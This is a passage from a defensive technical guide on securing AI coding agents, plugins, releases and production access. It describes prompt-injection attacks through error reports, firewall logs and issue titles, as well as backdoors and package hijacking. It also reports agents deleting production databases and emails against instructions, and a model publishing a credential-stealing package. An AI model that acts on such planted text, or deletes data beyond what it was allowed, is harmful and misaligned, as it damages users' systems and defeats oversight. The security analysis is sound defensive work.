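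Researchers have had some success detecting backdoors by looking inside models. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity, and these distinguished almost perfectly between when the model was about to misbehave and when it was in its normal state. But the researchers had created the backdoors themselves, and Anthropic warned that deception that arises naturally might look different inside a model. In 2026, Microsoft researchers published a method meant to reconstruct unknown triggers, partly by getting the model to output poisoned training data it has memorised. The method needs access to the weights and works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response.

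A clean result from these methods doesn't prove that a model has no backdoor. Provenance records can show which datasets and training code went into the model. This helps investigators once someone discovers a poisoned source. But a signed record can accurately list a poisoned dataset, so a valid signature doesn't show that the data is safe.

NIST's SP 800-218A, a 2024 supplement to its secure software development guidance, recommends that developers track where training data came from, analyse it for signs of poisoning and tampering before using it, and provide digests or signatures for their models. Organisations that acquire a model should verify its integrity and provenance, scan it and test it before use. The guidance covers adapters and configuration as well as weights. Following it can't rule out a backdoor, so a project should treat even a model with verified weights as an untrusted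 component.

### Keeping weights confidential

Signing also doesn't stop anyone from reading or copying a file. This matters when a company owns the weights, or has trained an adapter on private code that the adapter may partly reproduce.

The service that runs the model needs to read the weights, but developers and agents usually only need to send it prompts, so they can work without permission to open the weight files. SP 800-218A calls for protecting weights from unauthorised access, and RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) recommends limiting how many copies exist and how many people can access them.

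Encryption protects model weights on a stolen disk or in transit. But the server has to decrypt them to run the model, so someone who takes over the server may still be able to copy them. Confidential computing reduces this risk by decrypting data only inside a protected part of the processor. It needs suitable hardware and doesn't help if the approved program running there leaks the data.

Limits on outgoing traffic make large thefts slower and easier to notice. Anthropic introduced early versions of these limits in 2025 to protect its most capable models. The table shows how long a transfer would take under two limits.

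| File | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabyte per second |
|---|---|---|
| 140 GB of weights (70 billion parameters at two bytes each) | 19 minutes | 39 hours |
| The same weights compressed to 35 GB | 5 minutes | 10 hours |
| A 200 MB adapter | 2 seconds | 3 minutes |

A lower limit on transfer speed gives defenders time to react to the theft of a large model. It does almost nothing to protect a small adapter, which needs strict access rules instead. A thief can also spread a transfer over several weeks, so monitoring has to add up traffic over time.

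### Plugins, skills and MCP servers

Agents also use add-ons that people install in seconds and seldom inspect. Red Hat (2026) describes plugins for Claude Code that run without a sandbox and with all the user's permissions. Their updates aren't pinned to a version or digest, so reinstalling a plugin fetches whatever is on its default branch at that moment. GitHub Actions have the same weakness when a workflow refers to them by branch, and the runner often has deployment keys or cloud secrets.

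The same applies to MCP servers that run as packages on the user's machine. A configuration that accepts a range of versions can install a malicious release published after the review. Molecule AI rates unpinned packages in its own plugin template as a high-severity risk. A remote MCP server is harder to check, because its owner can change the code without sending the user anything. The user can verify the server's identity and ask to be warned when its tool descriptions change, but has to trust the owner about the rest.

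Pinning became important because attackers can take over an add-on that people already use. AIR, a company that sells security products for add-ons, reports that 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, were open to hijacking through the repositories behind them.<br>

AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes pinning as the industry's defense against this kind of takeover. A marketplace reviews a plugin at one commit and records that commit's identifier, and agents should then install only that version.

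Pinning a skill doesn't make that version safe, so someone still has to read it first. Red Hat notes that nothing automatically defends against malicious instructions in a skill. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) cites an analysis of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. This is far below the share with critical issues in Snyk's scan, but Snyk also counted problems such as exposed secrets.

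### Plugin4Shell: a pin that nobody compared with the code

In September 2026, AIR disclosed that four major coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) requested a plugin's pinned commit from Git but didn't check that they had received that commit. Git can interpret the same text as a commit identifier or as the name of something else, so an attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code. The agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version.

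Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. An attacker could therefore replace a harmless plugin without the user doing anything, and the new code would run with the user's permissions. AIR's figure of millions of agents refers to vulnerable agents, not known victims.

The missing check was step 2. After downloading the plugin, the agent should have read the identifier of the code on disk, compared it with the pin and refused to continue if they differed. A marketplace can't fully fix the flaw, because the agent resolves the pin on the user's machine. The marketplace can choose to accept plugins only from code hosts that forbid misleading branch names, but according to AIR this doesn't stop the version of the attack that affects Gemini CLI.

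Trent reports that Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had no fix for Copilot when AIR published its findings. Google retired Gemini CLI instead of fixing it and directed users to Antigravity. Users of an unfixed agent should turn off automatic plugin updates and compare the installed code with the pin themselves.

### The tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace

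On 29 October 2026, an attacker placed altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. Rojas (2026) notes in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* that the copies used the extension's genuine ID, so checking the name wouldn't have helped.

Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to a supplier, Fireworks, and that Fireworks exposed. The key gave the attacker access to stored agent sessions, a few of which contained working credentials. The attacker used these to get further into Cursor's systems and eventually reached the cache from which the marketplace delivers copies of extensions. The extensions' original source, the Open VSX registry, never had the malicious files.

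The altered extension was available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the extension tried to set up lasting remote access to the user's computer. On most machines this failed because of errors in the code and missing administrator rights. The extension still left behind the attacker's key and background scripts, so uninstalling it wasn't enough.

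The editor would have caught the change if it had compared the delivered file's digest with the digest of the same version on Open VSX. It would have had to get the second digest from Open VSX itself, because an attacker who controls the cache might also be able to change a digest stored there. Checking a signature from Anthropic before installation would also have caught the change, without a second download.

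The comparison fails if the attacker can publish to the original source, because the cache and the source would then contain the same malicious file. The Eclipse Foundation, which operates the Open VSX registry, confirmed in *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) that developers had leaked a small number of publishing tokens, which an attacker could use to publish or modify extensions. Delaying new versions for a few days gives other people time to notice a malicious release, but it also delays security fixes.

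### The fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face

In May 2026, someone copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model into a Hugging Face repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that the repository included a loading script that downloaded and ran password-stealing malware on Windows.

The repository reached first place on the platform's trending list and recorded about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, according to Expert Insights' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repository Racked Up 244,000 Downloads* (2026). HiddenLayer thinks the attacker probably inflated the download count. The number of victims is therefore likely much smaller, but the count may have made the repository look trustworthy. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer's report.

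Checking the publisher's identity (step 4) would have caught this attack. The account didn't belong to OpenAI, and a user could have found the real repository through a link on OpenAI's own site. Checking digests would not have helped, because the files arrived exactly as the attacker had published them. The attacker could also have signed the files, and only a verifier that checked for OpenAI's identity would have rejected the signature. Running the script in a virtual machine without credentials would have limited the damage for anyone who missed the false name.

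### Packages whose names a model invents

Language models sometimes suggest packages that don't exist, so there is no genuine publisher to check. Tencent (2026) found that the invented names are specific to each model and predictable, so an attacker can ask a popular model for code, register the package names it makes up and wait for an agent to install one. Tencent also warns that models choose outdated versions of real packages, which may have known flaws.

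Code editors have also recommended extensions whose names were unclaimed, without a model inventing those names. Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks* reports that Cursor, Windsurf and other editors based on Microsoft's VS Code inherited its list of recommended extensions. Some of these were missing from Open VSX, where the editors get their extensions, so anyone could have claimed their names there.

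An agent can even create a missing package itself. Trent describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which Claude Mythos 5 was taking part in a security evaluation with faulty isolation. The fictional setup instructions mentioned a Python package that didn't exist. The model created it, added code to steal credentials and published it on the real PyPI, believing it was still in a simulation. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it.

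Checking that a package exists isn't enough, because the attacker has already published it. The project should install only packages that match the exact versions and digests in its lockfile, which records every approved package. If the agent needs a new package, it can propose the addition as a staged write. A maintainer can then look for the package in the documentation of the software it supposedly supports, and check its publisher, age and source code. A download count is weaker evidence, as the fake OpenAI repository showed.

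Larger organisations can make agents install from an internal registry that contains only approved packages. This also helps when the package is real but malicious. Trent reports a case from September 2026 in which an attacker took over a developer's session with a coding assistant, and the assistant recommended a poisoned package. Malware then spread to about 100 of the company's repositories. An internal registry would not have supplied the package unless someone had already approved it. Somebody has to review requests promptly, though, or developers will look for ways around the registry.

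## Controlling merges, releases and production changes

Merges, releases and deployments determine which code reaches users. A flawed patch on a separate branch takes up some of a reviewer's time, but once someone merges and publishes it, the flaw reaches everyone who installs the next version. A stranger's injected instruction can affect the same people if the agent that reads it can also publish. These steps therefore need permissions that the agent writing or reviewing the code doesn't have.

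### From a proposed change to a release

A protected branch accepts changes only through pull requests that meet the project's conditions, usually that the tests pass and at least one reviewer approves. AWS recommends two approvals. The first comes after the security scans, when the reviewer can concentrate on whether the code is correct, and the second after integration testing, just before deployment.

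The approval has to come from someone other than the author. If an agent wrote the change, the developer who gave it the task should count as an author too. Otherwise one person, or a thief with that person's login, can have an agent write code and then approve it without anyone else's review. New commits should cancel earlier approvals, so that code added after a review needs a new approval.

Workflow files, build scripts and lockfiles need stricter rules because they determine how later jobs run. A small edit can switch off a test or pass a secret to another job. The project can require a named group to approve changes to these files, and deny its agents permission to edit workflow files.

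Only a separate release job should receive the publishing credential. Attaching the credential to a GitHub environment restricted to the main branch doesn't keep it from jobs started by the privileged `pull_request_target` event. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) explains that GitHub checks those jobs against the default branch, which is usually main. The environment should therefore also require a person's approval.

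Separate jobs can still affect each other through a cache, which stores files such as installed packages so later jobs don't have to download them again. If a job that reads strangers' issues can write to a cache that the release job uses, a stranger may get code into a release without changing the protected branch.

In June 2026, GitHub reduced this risk by limiting jobs started by events that outsiders can trigger to read-only access to the default branch's cache (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). Jobs started by a push or a schedule can still write to it. Because the restriction depends on the event, not on what the job reads, an agent that runs every night and reads the day's issues could still put a stranger's files in the cache. A release job that uses no cache avoids the problem but takes longer.

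A person can also check the finished package before release. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) announced staged publishing in May. The pipeline uploads a package to a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. Maintainers can restrict a trusted publishing rule to this queue, so a hijacked workflow can't release anything directly. The approver still has to inspect the package, since a malicious version may differ from the last one by a single line.

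After approval, a staged rollout limits the damage from whatever the reviewers missed. The company gives the new version to a small group first and watches for errors. If a service has a million users and the first stage covers 1% of them, a fault that shows up right away affects 10,000 people. Malicious code set to activate after a week could pass this stage unnoticed.

The team also needs a tested way to return to the previous version (rollback). Redeploying old code doesn't restore data that the new code has changed, so the test should include the database. Rollback is less effective for packages, because the publisher can withdraw a version but can't remove it from machines that have already installed it.

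### The Cline release of February 2026

On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program for Cline, an open-source coding agent. Cline's *Post-mortem* reports that the package differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. The altered version was current for about eight hours, from 3:26 to 11:23 a.m. Pacific time. The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites the security company StepSecurity's count of roughly 4,000 downloads in that time.

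The weakness dated from 21 December 2025, when Cline added an agent to sort new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent, and it could run shell commands. Its narrow GitHub token could not change the code, but its job shared a cache with the nightly release job, which held publishing credentials, so restricting the token was not enough to contain the agent.

The table lists the links in the chain that Cline describes, with a control that would have broken each one.

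| Link | Control that would have broken it |
|---|---|
| Any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue | Run it only for trusted users |
| Text in an issue's title could make the agent run code | Give the agent no shell and only the tools for reading and labelling issues |
| That code could place files in the cache used by the nightly release job | Use no cache in release jobs, or give the issue job read-only access |
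| The nightly job held a long-lived npm token | Use trusted publishing, and disallow tokens |
| The nightly token could also publish production versions | Publish nightly versions as a separate package with its own credential |
| The exposed token still worked after Cline tried to replace it | Test that the service rejects the old token |
| npm released the package without a maintainer's approval | Require staged publishing for every release |

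An approval requirement protects a release only if it applies to every credential that can publish the package. Cline told the researcher who found the flaw that its production releases already required a maintainer's approval, but the nightly token could be used to bypass it. Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* that npm tied the token to a package, and that Cline used the same package for nightly and production versions.

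Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January and tried several more times to reach the company. Cline acted only after Khan published the findings on 9 February, removing the workflow within 30 minutes. It also began replacing its credentials but deleted the wrong npm token. A management page showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked. On 10 February, Khan forwarded an anonymous message whose sender claimed to have working credentials. Cline replied the next day, six days before the unauthorised release, that it had revoked them all.

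The thief may not have followed the whole chain. Cline's post-mortem describes what an attacker could have done, but not how this one got the token. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, but couldn't tell whether they had entered through the issue agent. The controls in the table are justified either way, because Khan had shown in a copy of the repository that an issue title could make the agent run code.

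Cline found no unauthorised releases of its editor extensions or changes to its source code. It has since removed the issue agent, stopped using caches in jobs with publishing credentials and switched npm publishing to short-lived credentials.

### What AI reviewers catch and miss

Most of these controls depend on someone reviewing the change, and that reviewer may now be a model. Since September 2026, an approval from GitHub Copilot can count toward the number a repository requires (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). If a project requires only one approval, Copilot's may be the only one. The feature is in preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and new commits cancel Copilot's approval.

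GitHub estimates that an AI review costs between $0.05 and $5 in AI credits, depending on the effort setting. Whether the review should count as an approval depends on how many serious problems it misses.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on pull requests that had introduced known bugs into open-source Python projects. Across 174 cases, the best systems found about a third of the bugs, and two of them found nearly half of the most severe ones. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of the bugs, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judges a reviewer by whether its comments seem sensible can therefore badly overestimate how many bugs it catches.

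The strongest model in that test was GPT-5.2, which newer models have overtaken. The bugs had already got past the projects' own review, so finding a third of them is a good reason to add an AI reviewer, but not to remove the human one. Pereira and colleagues advise against letting these systems decide what to merge.

In *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), newer reviewers did much better at the narrower task of finding planted security flaws. Three of them caught 85–91% of the flaws. A second vendor's reviewer caught about two-thirds of the flaws a Claude reviewer had missed, which supports AWS's advice to use a different model for review where practical.

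AI reviewers do worst on the files that instruct agents. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026), Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code each raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised about changes to such files. The agents tended to miss rules that were false, unnecessary or out of date. The study counted only matches with the original concerns, so it doesn't show how many of the agents' other comments were correct. Human judgment is more important for these files because a test suite can't catch a false rule in them.

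People often don't supply that judgment. More than 70% of the instruction-file changes in the study received no substantive review, and 69% were part of a larger pull request, where a reviewer could easily overlook them. Requiring a named person to approve changes to these files would at least draw attention to them.

### Human review when agents write most of the code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a mid-sized software company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Pull requests had increased 3.1-fold and reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

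| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that the company later reverted did not rise. That is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but reverts don't capture unnoticed security flaws or code that has become harder to maintain.

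Reviewers may also become less careful as they get used to agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general. However, the agents may have improved, and the study did not directly measure code quality.

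Developers quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) suggest that scrutiny has declined partly because agents write polished code, which can make reviewers less suspicious, and because there may be no human author who can explain why the code works as it does.

Neither He and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues tested time pressure directly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) bases its discussion of time pressure on an experiment with AI assistance in pathology, whose results may not carry over to software. The field studies do show that a required human approval can become a formality when the number of changes grows faster than the number of reviewers.

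### Automatic approval of low-risk changes

One response is to stop asking people to review everything. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human inspection because they can consider the whole file, its tests and its history together, and don't get tired. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that OpenAI and StrongDM have already built systems in which agents develop software with little or no human involvement.

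Meta has published the most detailed evidence for a more limited approach. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe how a change written by an AI tool can go into the codebase without human review:

1. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code covered by financial-reporting controls and changes from tools that Meta hasn't vetted. For one major group of tools, the particular task must have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days.
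2. A statistical model estimates the risk of an incident. Depending on the tool's record and the organisation's settings, only changes in the safest 20% or 50% typically continue.
3. A language model reads the code. If it finds any sign of risk, the change goes to a person.
4. An approved change waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it.

The system, which also handles some changes written by people, had reviewed about 535,000 changes and merged about 332,000. Meta reverted the reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and they caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate.

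These figures show that automatic approval can work at scale, but not that it is safer than human review. The system was designed to pick safe changes, which should have caused fewer incidents whoever reviewed them. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't a causal estimate. Meta's results also exclude open-source code, so they provide little evidence about pull requests from strangers, who can write text to mislead the reviewer, as Isbarov and colleagues' tests showed.

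The best argument for automatic approval is that reviewers have limited attention. Without hundreds of formatting changes to approve, they can spend longer on a new login system. But a harmful change can look routine, and a company under pressure may keep expanding what counts as low risk.

An AI approval can reasonably count for a trusted author's change to documentation or tests, if fixed checks also pass and the change is easy to undo. It shouldn't be the only approval for a stranger's pull request or for changes to login code, dependencies, workflow files or agents' instructions. Someone should regularly review a random sample of the AI approvals, or the team will learn only about mistakes that cause visible failures.

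### When agents delete production data

Code review doesn't help if an agent can change production directly. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) records that in July 2025 a coding agent on the software-building platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database. The agent did this during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes, and after the user had repeatedly told it not to make any. An entry in the AI Incident Database, cited in *SNARE* (2026), puts the loss at 1,206 records about executives and at least 1,196 about companies.

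*SNARE* also cites a report that an agent in Cursor, running a Claude Opus model, deleted another company's production database in nine seconds. Nobody could have read an alert and stopped the agent in that time, so only limits already in place could have helped.

Neither case involved an attacker, which seems to be typical of incidents that become public. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) analysed 72 incidents from real use and found that 62 had no attacker and only two involved prompt injection. Among 89 attacks demonstrated by researchers, 76 used prompt injection. These counts probably understate attacks in real use, since a company notices a missing database immediately but may never discover a successful injection. Even so, a team that defends only against attackers would leave most of the real incidents reported so far unaddressed.

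The Replit case also shows why "don't change anything" in a prompt is not an access control. An agent can ignore an instruction or lose it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a user whose OpenClaw agent deleted emails without permission. According to the user, the agent had left out the instruction to wait for approval when it summarised their long conversation.

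Dangerous access can also go unnoticed because it has not yet caused harm. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had turned off approval prompts on machines with credentials that could reach production databases. Two of their agents deleted production tables. The company lost nothing because these were temporary tables that the developers had meant to rebuild, but no separate check would have stopped the agents from deleting something important.

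### Limiting what an agent can do in production

Agents with no access to production would be worse at fixing it. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) reports on Claude Code's handling of eight database incidents. In every incident that depended on interactions between simultaneous operations, the agent released a fix and later had to withdraw it. The most common obstacle was lack of access to the live system's state. Pinto proposes a safe way for agents to query that state within existing security controls. An agent diagnosing a fault needs to read some production data but rarely needs permission to delete any.

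Suppose an agent finds that an online shop has recorded 48 orders twice and proposes deleting the duplicates. A careful team could handle the deletion as follows:

1. **Separate environments.** The agent's normal credential can change data only in a test environment, which has its own accounts and database. In production, the agent can run a limited set of read-only queries.
2. **Dry run.** A tool outside the agent's control works out what the command would do without doing it, and lists the affected rows. If the list has 48,000 rows instead of 48, the command is wrong.
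3. **Temporary elevation.** A person approves that exact command. A separate service then runs it, using a credential that works only on the orders table and expires after ten minutes. The service stops if the number of rows has changed since the dry run.
4. **Deletion delay.** The database hides the rows at once but keeps them for seven days. The agent can't shorten this period or erase the rows itself.
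5. **Independent backups.** Copies are in a different account, and neither the agent's credentials nor the production system's can delete them.

Each control has its own weaknesses and costs:

| Control | What can still go wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate environments | Someone leaves a production credential on a test machine | Test data that differs from real data |
| Dry run | The command has effects that the tool doesn't predict, such as starting another program | Some operations have no realistic preview |
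| Temporary elevation | A tired person approves the wrong command | Slower repairs during an outage |
| Deletion delay | Nobody notices the mistake in time, or the agent overwrites data instead of deleting it | Storage, and conflicts with duties to erase personal data |
| Independent backups | The latest changes are missing, or the backup doesn't work | Storage and regular practice |

The amount of data a team can recover from backups depends on how often it makes them. If a deletion happens at a random moment, the team loses an average of 12 hours of changes with daily backups and 30 minutes with hourly ones. For a busy shop, that difference could be thousands of orders.

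A team should test its setup before relying on it. It can have the agent try to delete a harmless production table using the agent's normal credentials, and the attempt should fail. The team can then restore last night's backup to an empty database and time the restore.

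## Agents that read logs, alerts and incident data

The agent that found the duplicate orders could read production data but couldn't delete anything by itself. Read access still carries risks. Strangers write some of what a production system records, so a false entry can mislead the agent. Other entries contain secrets or personal data that the agent could pass on.

An agent that investigates incidents mostly reads telemetry. Logs record single events, metrics track quantities over time, such as failed requests per minute, and traces follow a request from one service to the next. Metrics are mostly numbers, but logs and traces often contain text that a visitor supplied.

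### How strangers' text gets into logs

Developers log the input that caused an error because they need it to find the fault. If someone requests a page that doesn't exist, the web server usually records the requested address. It may also record the user agent (the name the browser gives itself) and the referrer (the page the visitor supposedly came from). Whoever sends the request can put almost any text in these fields. A failed login can also leave the username the visitor tried in the log.

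Intruders can also plant text in cloud logs. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, point out that providers record filenames exactly as the uploader wrote them, so an intruder can choose one that reads like advice to an investigator. The paper describes an agent that investigates anyone who accesses a decoy, a storage area set up to attract intruders. The risk is greater when the decoy accepts uploads, because it invites intruders to add their own files.

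An agent that reads logs can still see the text of a blocked request. A firewall may stop the request before it reaches the application but copy its contents into a log so that security staff can see what it stopped.

Attackers have long used special characters to forge or cut off log entries. Strict formatting prevents much of this, but it doesn't stop a misleading sentence in a correctly formatted field, as Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues explain in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a USENIX Security 2026 paper on AI for IT operations (AIOps).

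### One error report, from browser to agent

Suppose an online shop uses Sentry, a service that collects errors from running software. A report can reach a coding agent as follows:

1. The shop's web pages contain Sentry's reporting code and a public key, called a DSN. The key allows the code to send error reports but not to read them.
2. A customer clicks "Pay" and the page fails. The reporting code collects the error message, the list of functions that were running and the customer's recent actions.
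3. The browser sends the report and the key to Sentry, which stores the report with the shop's other errors.
4. A developer asks a coding agent to investigate unresolved errors, and the agent requests them from Sentry's MCP server.
5. The server returns the report as text, and the harness adds it to the prompt as a tool result.
6. The agent compares the report with the code and proposes or applies a fix.

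Anyone can copy a site's Sentry key from the page and send a report about an error that never happened. Sentry can't require a password, because anonymous customers' browsers have to send reports. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) explains that the agent can't check whether a report came from a real crash. The report arrives through a tool the developer chose to install, which makes it look more trustworthy than a stranger's comment on a pull request.

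### Planted diagnoses that misled operations agents

Pasquini and colleagues tested whether an outsider could steer an operations agent in this way. They used three demonstration applications: a social network, a shop and a hotel booking site. The agents could read telemetry, run shell commands and submit a solution. The attack software had no information about the applications' internal workings. It explored their public pages and sent faulty requests containing planted text. The resulting errors set off an alert that started the agent.

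The planted text gave a plausible cause for the errors and a fix, rather than a direct command to the agent. The fix was to install software from the attacker's source, return to a version with a known flaw, or weaken a security setting.

The researchers tested every combination of three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful fixes five times. The agent proposed the attacker's fix in 90% of the 180 runs, although the paper's breakdown of failures lists 20 failed runs, which would make the rate 89%. The rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1. Both models are old, so these figures don't describe current products. Another model judged whether each proposed fix matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgments they checked by hand.

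In the hotel application, the attack succeeded 82% of the time, even though the attacker could add text only to web addresses in traces, where encoding garbled it. In a separate test, agents that inspected the system on a schedule, rather than in response to an alert, accepted the planted fix in 11 of 15 runs.

The researchers also tried ordinary prompt injections, which kept the harmful request but introduced it with ten well-known phrases, such as an order to ignore previous instructions. None of these attacks worked, and in more than half of the runs the agent recognised the text as malicious. The planted diagnoses probably succeeded because they gave the agent the cause and fix it was looking for. Two commercial detectors, Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2, flagged none of the planted diagnoses, and a research detector, DataSentinel, flagged 15%.

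Human approval may not catch a false diagnosis either. The agents often added true details that the attacker hadn't supplied, such as the exact version of the web server. An engineer who checks those details will find them correct, which makes the false explanation more convincing.

### Misleading an analyst that has no tools

A model that only reads security logs can still help an intruder by overlooking an attack. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o mini, which had to classify log entries, summarise them or recommend a response. Each test used 200 invented entries, and the researchers planted text in the 120 that recorded attacks.

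Two of the four kinds of text tested often changed how a log entry was classified. One falsely claimed that a security administrator had approved the entry, and the other imitated the end of the log and then added a verdict that the entry was harmless. Direct orders to ignore instructions and orders disguised as encoded data never worked.

The table shows how often they misled the model. The last two defences also included the field markings from the first.

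| Task and planted text | No defence | Fields marked as untrusted data | Keyword filter added | Fixed answers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, false approval | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification, false ending | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false approval | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, false ending | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation, false approval | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
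| Recommendation, false ending | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Across these six rows, the average rate falls from about half to just under a quarter with either of the last two defences. Pandey and Bhujang report lower averages, 26.6% without a defence and 11.8% with fixed answers, because their averages also include the two kinds of text that rarely worked. Many of the rates have a margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points, so some smaller differences may be due to chance.

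Limiting the model to a fixed list of answers helped less than one might expect. It stops the model from repeating a stranger's words, but the model can still choose the wrong answer.

Summaries were the most vulnerable, and their errors were hard to detect. With no defence, the false ending led the model to leave the attack out, describe it mildly or conclude that nobody needed to act, but never to explicitly label it harmless. Software that searches summaries for a false "benign" label would have missed almost all of these failures.

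The study covers one small, older model and no real production logs, but it shows that removing an agent's tools isn't enough if people rely on its summaries to decide which alerts to investigate.

### Tenet's tests on Sentry, Cloudflare and Datadog

Tenet tested similar attacks on products that companies use. In June 2026 it sent Sentry false error reports containing a "resolution" formatted like Sentry's guidance. When a developer asked Claude Code or Cursor to investigate, the agent ran a command from the report and downloaded Tenet's test package. Tenet called the technique "Agentjacking" and measured an 85% success rate, according to Callahan's *Agentjacking* (2026). The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore such text.

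In August, Tenet extended the work to Cloudflare, which filters and routes web traffic, and Datadog, which collects telemetry, and called this version "Ghostjacking". In the Cloudflare attack, the firewall blocked a request and logged its user agent field, which contained a false security finding. An agent reviewing the blocked requests then tried to fix the finding by changing the company's domain settings, which let the attacker redirect its web and email traffic. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports a 90% success rate against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6.

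Tenet also used one AI session to develop an attack against another. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports that each refusal revealed wording the target would accept.

These success rates come from Tenet's own tests. Its other figures describe exposure, and an attack would need further conditions:

| What Tenet found | What an attack would also need |
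|---|---|
| 2,388 organisations with exposed Sentry keys | An agent that reads the error reports and can run commands |
| More than 2,700 public Datadog tokens | An agent that reads the logs and can run commands |
| 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare setup | An agent that reviews blocked requests and can change settings |

Tenet also saw more than 100 agents act on its planted Sentry reports, including some at real organisations. This is stronger evidence than a public key, but these agents ran the researchers' own code. None of these figures is a count of companies that attackers have compromised.

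Tenet confirmed a potentially susceptible Cloudflare setup at six Fortune 500 companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) began by saying that half of Fortune 500 companies were vulnerable. It based this on figures that 42% of them use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog, which don't show whether those companies connect an agent to either product.

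### Sentry's reply and the claim that nothing catches the attack

Sentry responded to the June report by blocking one string from Tenet's test. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Agentjacking* that Sentry's engineers called the underlying problem "technically not defensible" at the point where reports enter the service, and left the main fix to the makers of models and agents.

Sentry is right that it can't reliably tell real errors from invented ones when they arrive, and an attacker can reword a report to avoid a filter for one string. But its reply doesn't rule out protections in the MCP server it runs to pass reports to agents. That server could mark the fields that outsiders can write, or leave them out unless a developer asks for them.

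Tenet said that "nothing catches" the attack and that the only place left to stop it was the running agent. These claims also need some caution, because Tenet is a startup that sells protection against rogue agents and benefits if customers believe them.

The claim is correct for controls that check only identity, because the agent uses the developer's real credentials and its actions look authorised. Vaughan makes the same point but lists five defences in OpenAI's Codex that Vaughan says do work. Tenet itself advised in August that denying outbound network access by default "alone stops the attacker's download and the data leak", according to Infosecurity Magazine. Tenet also released a free tool that denies this access by default and requires human approval for every command.

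Blocking outbound access wouldn't stop the Cloudflare attack, however. The agent doesn't need to download anything or contact the attacker, because it changes the domain settings through a service it has permission to use. A read-only Cloudflare credential would prevent the change, as would a reviewer who recognised that the finding was false.

### Replacing strangers' text with placeholders

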